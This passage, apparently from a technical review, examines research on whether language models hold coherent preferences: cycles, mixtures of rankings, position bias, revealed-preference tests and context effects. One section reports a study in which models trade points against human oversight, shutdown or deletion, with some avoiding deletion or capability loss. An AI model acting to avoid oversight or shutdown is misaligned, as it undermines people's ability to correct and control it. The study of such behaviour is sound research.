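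Mazeika and colleagues' best argument is that the answers came from separate conversations. GPT-4o couldn't check its answer about the kayak when it was choosing between a parrot and a horse, yet thousands of its answers fit one ranking. Something stable in the model must be producing that ranking. They also looked for it inside three Llama models. Probes of the internal activity predicted choices little better than chance in the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, but almost as well as scores fitted directly to the choices in the largest, which has 70 billion.

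GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also ranked the outcomes in much the same order when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, or put the questions after long stretches of software work.

These results are strong evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence that the ranking is the model's own in any interesting sense. Larger models' scores increasingly resembled one another, even across companies, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. Almost everyone would rather see poverty fall than an asteroid hit the Earth, so a model that had only learned what people say about such outcomes would rank them very consistently. Mazeika and colleagues accept that one could call this a training bias, but reply that a utility function has far more structure than a bias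 and that a system could act to maximise it.

The 92% accuracy needs careful interpretation because many random pairs in a list this varied are easy to predict, such as whether GPT-4o prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike. Accuracy on close pairs alone would be more informative. A cycle rate under 1% could also still allow many cycles, because 500 outcomes form 20.7 million triples, and 1% of those is about 207,000.

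### Contradictions that are not cycles

Suppose a model chooses A over B on 70% of runs, B over C on 80% and A over C on 60%. The majority choices rank the outcomes A, B, C, so a count of cycles would be zero. But if each outcome had one fixed score, the gap between A and C would be larger than either of the other two gaps, so the model should choose A over C on more than 80% of runs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the figure would be about 90%.

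*Strong stochastic transitivity* is the condition that this model breaks. It says that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then

P(A ≻ C) ≥ max(P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C))

The amount by which a triple falls short is its deficit, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such deficits in seven open-weight models. They gave the models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers and asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two called for judgement and asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. They took the car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that had already collected human answers. They showed every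 model each pair in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

Some deficits will appear by luck in any finite set of answers. To estimate how large these would be, Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a curve in which the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their averages. They then used the curve to generate 1,000 artificial sets of choices. The real deficits were significantly larger than the artificial ones in nearly all of the 28 combinations of model and task. They were still too large to attribute to luck when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so mixing different prompts hadn't caused them.

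Some of the contradictions were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the results. This is a little too strong, because their argument assumes that the noise has the same spread for every item. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use lets the spread differ between items. If A's score varies a lot and the scores of B and C barely vary, A could beat B 70% of the time, B could beat C 80% of the time, and A could beat C only 75% of the time. One noisy ranking would then produce a deficit of 0.05. But uneven noise cannot explain a cycle or the 60% in the triple above, because under the Thurstonian model A must beat C at least as often as the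 smaller of the other two figures, in this case 70%.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model has several rankings, each consistent, and uses one or another when it answers. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect among voters in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings for a third of its answers.

| Share of answers | Best | Middle | Worst |
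|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Apple | Pear | Quince |
| One third | Pear | Quince | Apple |
| One third | Quince | Apple | Pear |

Apple is above pear in two of the three rankings, pear is above quince in two, and quince is above apple in two. The pooled answers therefore form a cycle, with a two-thirds majority at every step, even though none of the individual rankings contains a cycle.

There is some reason to expect this in an LLM. It learns from text by millions of authors who disagree about values, and developers then train it on feedback from many people, who may judge the same answer differently.

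To estimate the rankings, Chawla and colleagues fit a *mixture* of Bradley–Terry models:

P(x ≻ y) = Σ w_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) P_k(x ≻ y)]

Here w_k is the share of answers that come from ranking k, P_k is the Bradley–Terry probability under that ranking, and α_k is how often the model guesses. LLMs sometimes say they are guessing when they face a hard ethical choice. For example, if the model guesses 20% of the time and would otherwise choose x with probability 0.75, it chooses x on 70% of runs (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7).

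They then calculate an effective number of rankings, the way Graham and colleagues calculate an effective number of positions. Human answers to the Moral Machine split into three rankings with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. Equal shares would have given 3. The estimates for five of the seven models are as follows.

| | Car dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
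|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – |

The figures close to 5 are unreliable. Chawla and colleagues allowed at most five rankings, and on artificial data their method worked well with up to four but less well with five.

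On the car dilemmas, the most common human ranking protected children and pregnant women. The second most common favoured doctors and executives over these groups, and averaging all the answers would have hidden this disagreement. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the most common human one (rank correlation 0.68). But on jokes, the same model's effective number of rankings was 3.12, so the number depends on the task as well as the model.

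A model can have several rankings without having several value systems, as the results for cities show. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B put it 41st in its main ranking and third in rankings that accounted for 41% of its answers. The model is presumably confused about Denver. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from a real plurality of values. But Qwen 2.5 14B had about three effective rankings on city populations and nearly three on the car dilemmas, and these counts don't show whether its moral answers reflect three outlooks or another kind of confusion.

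When Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking for most models and tasks. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The researchers didn't compare the mixture with a Thurstonian model, which lets noise differ between outcomes, and such differences might account for some of the gain.

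Coexisting rankings also can't fully explain the deficits. In eight of the 28 combinations, including Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the mixture reduced to a single ranking, but the deficits were still too large for evenly spread noise to produce.

### When reversing the order changes the ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI pairs of one-sentence scenes and had them choose the morally worse scene in each pair. In each scene, somebody violates one of seven moral principles. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty.

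Seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues wrote out the pairs for six levels of severity and presented each in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 across the five models. They read off the probabilities that a model assigned to "1" and "2" as the start of its reply, which gives an exact figure from a single question instead of an estimate from repeated answers. But the model has to answer without reasoning first, and it might choose differently if it could reason.

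In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices formed a ranking. This is far more than expected by chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns for 21 choices are free of contradictions. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

The rankings also depended on the order of the scenes. Wasson and colleagues could compare six sets per model with reversed copies, making 30 comparisons in all. Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or the contradictions that prevented a ranking, in 26 of them. In one set for xAI's model Grok, reversal moved violations of physical care from the worst of the seven to the second-mildest.

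*Position bias*, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears, can even make a model with no preference between the outcomes appear to rank them. If an evaluator always lists the two outcomes in a pair alphabetically, a model that always picks the first option will produce an alphabetical ranking with no cycles. When the evaluator reverses the pairs, the model will produce the reverse ranking. Grok's ranking almost completely reversed in that set, which a strong position bias could cause.

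Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models had a clear ranking, and these rankings were nearly identical, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. Most people in an earlier study gave the same ranking. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Wasson and colleagues regard the agreement as a product of averaging. I think some of it may be real, because averaging can also reveal a tendency that position bias obscures in individual sets. But that tendency may not concern moral principles. Human raters judged the physical-care scene more severe than the loyalty scene at every level, so the models may just have been picking the more severe scene.

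They also checked whether each set could come from a mixture of rankings. Any ranking that places A above B and B above C must place A above C, which limits what a mixture can produce:

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1

The three fruit rankings give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. The fruit trader from the money pump follows its cycle every time, which gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so no mixture of rankings can produce its choices. The triple with a deficit of 0.2 gives 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.9. A mixture can produce it, for example one that uses A > B > C on 60% of runs, B > C > A on 20%, C > A > B on 10%, and C > B > A on 10%.

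With seven principles there are further conditions, and only 13 of the 60 sets met them all. The apparent conflict with Chawla and colleagues may arise because this test is stricter. Wasson and colleagues require all 21 probabilities to fit some mixture exactly, in one order of presentation, so a modest position bias could make a set fail. A mixture that fits imperfectly may still predict new choices better than a single ranking does.

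(The name "random utility model" is a trap here. Wasson and colleagues use it for any mixture of rankings, on the grounds that each draw of noisy scores puts the outcomes in some order. Chawla and colleagues reserve it for noise around a single set of scores.)

### Telling noise, position bias and several rankings apart

A model might split its choices 50–50 between two outcomes because it chooses at random, always picks whichever option is listed first, or switches between two opposite rankings.

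| Cause | When the evaluator reverses the order | With many more runs | Several pairs within one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | Percentages stay the same | Deficits from chance shrink | Mostly the same ranking, with slips between close outcomes |
| Position bias | The chosen outcome changes | The effect remains | Answers follow the position of the options |
| Several rankings | Percentages stay the same | Deficits remain | Answers fit one ranking, which differs between runs |

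The easiest way to check whether order affects a model's choice is to reverse the two options. If a model always chooses x when x comes first and never when it comes second, it chooses x 50% of the time on average, but order fully determines each choice. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use "always pick A" to express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. They found that averaging the two orders made fitted scores predict held-out pairs much better in a wide range of models. This only partly supports their interpretation, because averaging would also help if the bias were simply a defect. The choice between $3,000 and a car is better evidence, because GPT-4o chose by label only when the two options were close in value.

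Position bias may be harmless in a test that averages the results from both orders of every pair. It is much more harmful when a model makes a real choice, because the user usually presents the options in one order and acts on the answer. Evaluators should report the results for each order as well as the average.

Extra runs make it easier to tell a real preference from noise. A model with no preference will often split 20 answers 12 to 8, which looks like a slight preference and can produce a spurious deficit or cycle. With 2,000 answers, the equivalent split of 1,200 to 800 is very unlikely by chance.

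Coexisting rankings are the hardest to identify, because percentages for separate pairs may not distinguish them from random choice. If a model follows one ranking on half its runs and the exact opposite on the other half, every pair comes out at 50–50, as it would for a model that chooses at random. The evaluator can tell the two apart by asking about several pairs within one run, since only the model that chooses at random will sometimes contradict itself. However, the model has access to its earlier answers during the run, and may give later answers that fit them even if it has no underlying ranking.

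Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings they infer, and that noise affecting several items together could produce the same pattern of choices. They suggest checking models' written reasoning or internal activity for signs of the different rankings. If a model mentioned vulnerability in its reasoning whenever it followed one ranking, and social status whenever it followed another, the evidence for a mixture of rankings would be much stronger.

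Questions with known answers make a useful control. An evaluator who finds three rankings of moral outcomes should run the same procedure on questions about city populations before concluding that the model has three moral outlooks.

### A ranking without a goal

Gemma 4 31B ranks American cities by population with hardly any sign of a second ranking. An evaluator could give each city a score and use the scores to predict the model's answers to new pairs, but this would not show that the model is trying to make any city bigger. The scores summarise its answers about which city has more people. A good fit to preferences over outcomes may likewise only summarise what a model says when asked which outcome it prefers. The alphabetical chooser would pass every test in this section if the evaluator kept the descriptions fixed.

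Role-play helps show the difference between coherent choices and goal-directedness. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted scores to its choices. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One model can thus produce quite different rankings on request without necessarily pursuing the aims of anyone it imitates. The ranking it gives without a named role might be its own or that of the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play.

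Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that the scores carry over to questions that aren't multiple-choice. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. But the model didn't have to do anything to save the painting, so its answer is still a stated preference. It could name the same painting every time and still make no effort to save it if it controlled the museum's sprinklers.

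## Testing trade-offs when amounts, odds and prices vary

A model can rank 500 fixed outcomes without a cycle and still be inconsistent about amounts. For example, it might prefer twelve apples to ten, ten apples to a melon, and the melon to twelve apples, which forms a cycle. An evaluator who asked only about ten apples would miss this cycle.

Varying the amount is also a harder test because the evaluator knows in advance how different amounts should rank. When a program fits scores to a fixed list of items, it can give a kayak whatever score best matches the model's choices. But if extra apples are welcome, twelve apples must score at least as high as ten, which makes it harder to find scores that fit whatever the model chose.

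### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test of this kind from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. They chose outcomes with a quality that can be stronger or weaker and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. One ladder, based on a person being happy for ten minutes, goes from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. After human review, 35 ladders were revised, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the order of the versions was clear. Of the 146 ladders, 100 were kept.

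Ajayi and colleagues then compared every rung with 30 outside outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one fixed rival as the rungs improved. If p₁ is the share for the lowest rung and p₇ the share for the highest, a coherent model should satisfy

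p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Their main score, *strict monotonicity*, is the percentage of curves that never dip. For example, a curve of 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85 passes, but it would fail if the fifth value were 0.45.

When models chose directly between two options from the same ranked series, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When the options were instead compared with something outside the series, only 59.5% of the curves showed a choice rate that never fell as the options improved. In an example from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, the open model GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose a happy human over an alligator less often than it chose a mildly happy human over the alligator.

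| Curves without a dip | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering greatly improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, slightly improved those of Nemotron and Opus, and lowered GLM's. Model size did not reliably predict scores. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with capability. They suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

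### How much of the failure is real

A coherent model can easily fail the strict test by bad luck. If a model's true chances of choosing the seven rungs were exactly the figures in the passing curve above, and its 20 answers per rung were independent, more than half of its measured curves would contain a dip. Luck probably mattered less in the experiment, because Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model nearly always pick its most probable word, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Still, an evaluator should estimate what a coherent but slightly noisy model would score before treating any score below 100% as incoherence.

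A dip can also occur without a preference cycle. If a model chooses mild happiness over the alligator on 95% of runs and ordinary happiness over it on 90%, it still prefers both to the alligator. The dip is then a deficit like those Chawla and colleagues measured, which is a milder fault than a cycle.

On the other hand, a model can pass by ignoring the rungs. One that always answers "A" would choose every rung exactly half the time, because the evaluator reverses the order for half the questions. Its curves would all be flat, and it would score 100%. Comparing rungs directly would expose this model, since it would be right only half the time.

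Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat curves. With reasoning on, a statistical test found a reliable trend in 58% of its curves, compared with an average of 77% across all models. Some of its high score may come from choices that vary little with the amount, although flat curves can be sensible when the rival is far better or far worse than every rung.

GLM-4.5 Base, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant, had the lowest score, 10.1%. The slides present this as strong support for the view that such a model contains many possible characters and that later training selects from them. But Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its exact probabilities instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. Its curves were among the closest to a smooth one-way trend, which suggests the scoring method explains much of the gap.

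Models responded to the amounts. For about 95% of ladders, knowing the rung improved predictions of answers held back from the fit significantly more than it did when Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the rungs. The models had the general direction right but often got individual steps wrong.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that these errors aren't just noise, because noise would be spread evenly across subjects. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species had no dip, compared with 39% of curves about personal freedom. This is weak evidence, since there were only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom. Noise also wouldn't be spread evenly, because it produces more dips where the rung and the rival are close in value.

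### Shopping on a budget

Economists test trade-offs by giving someone a budget and recording what they buy as prices change. Suppose a system has £10 to spend on apples and pears and makes these purchases.

| Prices | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples £1, pears £2 | 2 apples and 4 pears | £10 | £8 |
| Apples £2, pears £1 | 4 apples and 2 pears | £10 | £8 |

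When pears were expensive, the system bought two apples and four pears, although it could have bought four apples and two pears for £8 and spent the other £2 on more fruit. It apparently preferred the basket with more pears. But when apples were expensive, it bought four apples and two pears, although the other basket was cheaper. No utility function in which more fruit is better can explain both purchases.

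A system breaks the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) if a chain of its purchases shows that it likes basket x at least as much as basket y, but x cost less than y when it bought y. Afriat's theorem states that a set of purchases obeys GARP exactly when some utility function in which more is better explains all of them (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

The *Afriat efficiency index* measures how badly a system breaks the rule. The evaluator counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the system spent. The index is the highest value of e below which no contradiction remains. Here each rejected basket cost £8 when the system spent £10. Both baskets count as affordable until e falls below 8/10, which removes the contradiction, so the index is 0.80.

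An index of 1 normally means there is no contradiction. Economists often read 0.80 as meaning the system wastes up to 20% of its budget. In this example, a trader could collect exactly that share by buying each basket for £8 when it is cheap and selling it to the system for £10 when prices change, making £4 on the £20 the system spends. The share a trader could collect doesn't always match the index in this way, and Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has criticised common interpretations of the index. The index depends only on the most serious contradiction, so a system with one bad pair of purchases can score the same as a system with fifty. An evaluator should therefore also report the number of contradictions.

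The index can also equal 1 when choices contradict each other, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, provided the system spends its whole budget each time.

A high score means little if the test is easy. If a system divided its £10 at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely, it would contradict itself on these two budgets only one time in nine. More goods and more budgets make passing by luck much harder. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, higher than people scored in similar experiments. The study had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, so a richer test might find more contradictions. A system can also earn a perfect score by always spending half its money on each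 good, whatever the goods are.

### Changing the odds

An evaluator can test the independence axiom by scaling down the odds of two gambles. Suppose a system chooses £30 for certain over an 80% chance of £40. The evaluator then divides both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of £30 or a 20% chance of £40. If the system now picks the £40 gamble, it violates independence. If winning nothing has zero utility, the first choice requires U(£30) > 0.8 × U(£40), but the second requires 0.25 × U(£30) < 0.2 × U(£40), which simplifies to U(£30) < 0.8 × U(£40).

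This test is much less informative if the prompt includes an instruction to maximise money. The 80% chance of £40 is worth £32 on average, more than £30, and the 20% chance is worth £8, more than £7.50. A system that can multiply will choose the £40 gamble both times and pass. The result shows that the system can follow that instruction, but not how it would weigh risk without it.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Some tasks specified a clear goal while others left room for the model's own judgement, so the overall compliance score mixes skill at following a goal with consistency of preference.

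They also offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reasoned first, it almost always chose whichever option had the higher average payout, though it hadn't been told to maximise money. In an illustration where the choice is between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, the model begins its reasoning by saying that it should maximise its profit. Reasoning may therefore lead a model to adopt a goal that isn't in the prompt.

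Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a gamble with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds. When the prompt told it to feel fear, it refused nearly every gamble, and when the prompt told it to feel anger, it accepted some gambles whose average payout was lower than the sure sum. Yet emotional prompts only modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms, so a single sentence can apparently change a model's preferences much more than its consistency.

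In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between portfolios without being told what goal to pursue. For example, one portfolio had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (the typical spread around that return) of 10%, while another had an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to reply with a single label and could not reason first. Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores behind each label for open models, and estimated the other models' preferences from repeated answers.

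| Property | What it requires here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Choosing a portfolio that is better on return and risk | Perfect or nearly so |
| Transitivity | Ranking portfolios without cycles | Perfect or nearly so |
| Continuity | Responding smoothly to small changes in return and risk | Perfect or nearly so |
| Reflexivity | Treating identical portfolios alike, wherever they are listed | Among the weakest |
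| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a third is added | Among the weakest |

Suppose a model chooses portfolio A over B 60% of the time. If a portfolio C that is worse than both is added and the model picks it 5% of the time, the last property requires the model to pick A 57% of the time and B 38%, which keeps the odds at 1.5 to 1. In the experiment, adding a clearly inferior option could change the odds between the others. Buchanan and Foster found that these changes mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one portfolio, and changed which one it chose only when two were nearly tied.

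They also tested completeness, but only by requiring the model to answer with one of the offered labels, which can't reveal gaps in its preferences.

Models chose the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk 97.3% of the time. This near-perfect monotonicity is compatible with the dips that Ajayi and colleagues found, because the portfolios could be compared on a shared scale. Models had trouble when the alternative was something quite different, such as an alligator's life.

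Every model in the portfolio test was risk averse, meaning it would give up some expected return for less risk. The degree of risk aversion differed between developers. Qwen3-4B was close to risk neutral in the lotteries, perhaps because it could reason before answering. An evaluator who reports a model's attitude to risk should therefore state whether the model reasoned and whether the prompt set a goal.

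### Paying to score points

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested trade-offs that concern the model itself. In their game, a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a penalty. Depending on the version, the penalty is human oversight, a temporary shutdown, deletion, less computing power or the loss of some capabilities. In a sixth version, choosing 2 gives the model free time. The penalty or reward ranges from 0 to 10, and they collected 50 answers at each level. They tested eight models on all six versions, for 48 combinations.

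| Pattern as the cost or reward rises | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choices change smoothly | 1 | 2.1% |
| Choices switch sharply | 4 | 8.3% |
| Choices change weakly or irregularly | 17 | 35.4% |
| No detectable trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

In the November 2025 version, the abstract gives the share of combinations with meaningful coherence as 10.4%, but the introduction gives 8.3%. The 10.4% figure is correct under the study's own definition, which counts four sharp switches and one smooth change among 48 combinations. The 8.3% figure matches the four sharp switches alone. The introduction also gives the number of models as seven, but the results cover eight.

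Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the smooth change, becoming less willing to take the three points as the loss of capabilities grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed one of the sharp switches, taking the points until the chance of deletion reached 50% and then stopping.

These figures don't show that most models are incoherent, because the prompt states that the model's goal is to maximise its points, and choosing 3 always does that. Gemini 1.5 Pro never changed its behaviour as the stakes rose in any version of the game, so it counts as having no trade-off, but its choices were completely consistent. As in the lotteries, the instruction makes it hard to tell whether a model is obeying or is indifferent to the stakes.

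The categories also depend on how smooth a change is. When the trade-off involved a loss of capabilities, Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other. This was a larger change than in Gemini's smooth case, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed it as weak because it was irregular. They acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

A model might avoid shutdown only because it expects to earn more points later. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost as before, which is evidence against that explanation. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they interpret as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect hardly changed, from −0.20 to −0.16, and the smaller sample, ten answers at each level instead of 50, is enough to explain the lost significance.

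### Training a model to be coherent

Developers could also use an efficiency index in training, since a computer can calculate it without knowing the right answer. Andrews proposes generating artificial choice problems, collecting a model's answers, and penalising the model when no consistent set of beliefs or preferences fits them. He describes three penalties, each of which is zero exactly when the answers can be *rationalised*, meaning that some objective of the right kind explains them. For purchases, this equivalence relies on random prices to avoid the exact ties mentioned earlier.

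| What the model is asked for | When the penalty is zero | Example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of related events | One set of probabilities fits | 60% for rain and 60% for no rain | 0.10 |
| Purchases at different prices | One utility function fits | The apples and pears above | 0.20 |
| Payouts that depend on an uncertain event | One set of beliefs and one utility function fit | The same amounts, as payouts for rain and dry weather | 0.50 |

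The penalty for incoherent probabilities is the profit that a bettor can guarantee for each pound at stake. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and also gives no rain a 60% chance. It should then pay 30p for a ticket worth 50p if it rains, and another 30p for a ticket worth 50p if it doesn't. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects 60p, pays out 50p whatever the weather, and keeps 10p.

For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index, here 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The penalty for payouts is similar, but the evaluator discounts payouts instead of budgets. A payout of 4 counts as larger than a payout of 2 only if 4 × e is still larger than 2. The contradiction disappears when e falls to 0.50, so the penalty is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The three penalties use different scales, so a penalty of 0.50 does not necessarily indicate a worse fault than a penalty of 0.20.

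Testing beliefs and preferences together can reveal contradictions that the budget test misses. Suppose a pound paid out if it rains costs one token, and a pound paid out if it stays dry costs two. With 15 tokens, a system buys £5 of each payout. The prices then swap, and with 14 tokens it buys £6 for rain and £2 for dry weather. The system passes the budget test, because its earlier choice would now cost 15 tokens, more than it has. But it has shifted towards rain payouts just as they became relatively more expensive. No expected-utility maximiser would do this if its beliefs stayed the same and each extra pound were worth no more to it than the last.

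Andrews emphasises that these tests are exhaustive. If a model's purchases carry no penalty, they are consistent with maximising some utility function, and no further test of the same purchases can show otherwise. Earlier tests usually checked a few chosen properties, so a model could pass them and still violate another. The guarantee covers only the answers collected, and a model could still contradict itself on the next question. Andrews therefore suggests having a second model search for difficult problems, and rewording each problem so that contradictions between the versions count too.

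He doesn't report training a model this way, though he cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues also hope to use their framework as a training reward. Rewarding strict monotonicity alone would be risky, because a model could get a perfect score by ignoring amounts, like the one that always answers "A". A developer would also have to reward correct comparisons between rungs.

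These penalties can't determine which objective a model ends up with. The fruit buyer could remove its contradiction by buying four apples and three pears when pears are expensive, or by buying three apples and four pears when apples are expensive. Either change brings the penalty to zero, but the first makes the buyer's choices lean towards apples and the second towards pears. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as a supplement to other training signals.

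Developers can supply the objective separately. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards several preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. When the objective is unknown, an evaluator can try to estimate it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then calculate which costs would best explain that decision.

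Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster or a grocery shopper, and testing consistency only within that role. He argues that it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. That is reasonable for a model playing fictional characters, but the water company's agent could have a penalty of zero both as a maintenance planner and as a budget cutter, while valuing the prevention of the same leak very differently in each role.

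## Testing whether preferences survive a change of task

To detect a clash like the one between the water company agent's two jobs, an evaluator has to keep the choice the same and change the task around it.

### One choice in three settings

The evaluator picks two outcomes, A and B, and writes several tasks in which a system might have to choose between them. Each task needs at least two wordings, both orders of the options and many runs, so that the evaluator can measure how much the answers vary with wording, order and chance before interpreting a shift between tasks. Suppose a model chooses A at the following rates, averaged over both orders.

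| Context | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Reddit post | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| No context | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The wording effect is the largest gap between two wordings in the same context, here 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04. The context effect is the largest gap between context averages:

context effect = 0.79 − 0.32 = 0.47

Each rate comes from 100 runs, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.04. The gap of 0.47 is more than ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it.

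The model favours A in a news article but B in a Reddit post, a reversal hidden by the overall average of 0.57, which looks like a mild preference for A. The drop from 0.79 to 0.59 when the model has no context could mean that it likes A less or that it is choosing more randomly. Random choice pulls a rate towards 0.5 but not past it, so only the Reddit figure shows a changed preference.

### What earlier checks left out

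Earlier studies found that models' preferences were very stable, but they mostly varied how the questions were presented. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, tried translations, typing errors and unrelated text. Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions comparing countries, cities and neighbourhoods, and concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North. It gave the same answer 97% of the time when they reversed the options. Like rotating a grid world, these checks did not change the task the model was doing while it chose.

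In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated both studies on a smaller scale and varied the job, which they call the *deployment context*. The five contexts were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a vlog (a video diary), and a neutral version with only the question.

The researchers set the context with a line before the question, such as "You are writing a reddit post", and used a second line after the options to tell the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing an option. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and together they made over 1.2 million choices.

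### Countries in five contexts

The first experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, have more or less factual answers. The models compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order and context.

Trhlik and colleagues compared contexts two at a time with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, using only the choices that stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed (about 80% of the total). For each pair of countries, the test compares how often a given country wins in each context, then pools the evidence from all 105 pairs. Pooling can make the test miss differences between contexts, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

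Five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts gave 300 comparisons. If context made no difference, about 15 would be significant at the 5% level by chance, but 111 (37%) were. The share was 40% for the questions of taste and 31% for the factual ones.

They then ran two controls on Llama 3.3 70B. In one they reworded the lines that set the context, and in the other they changed the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

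| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
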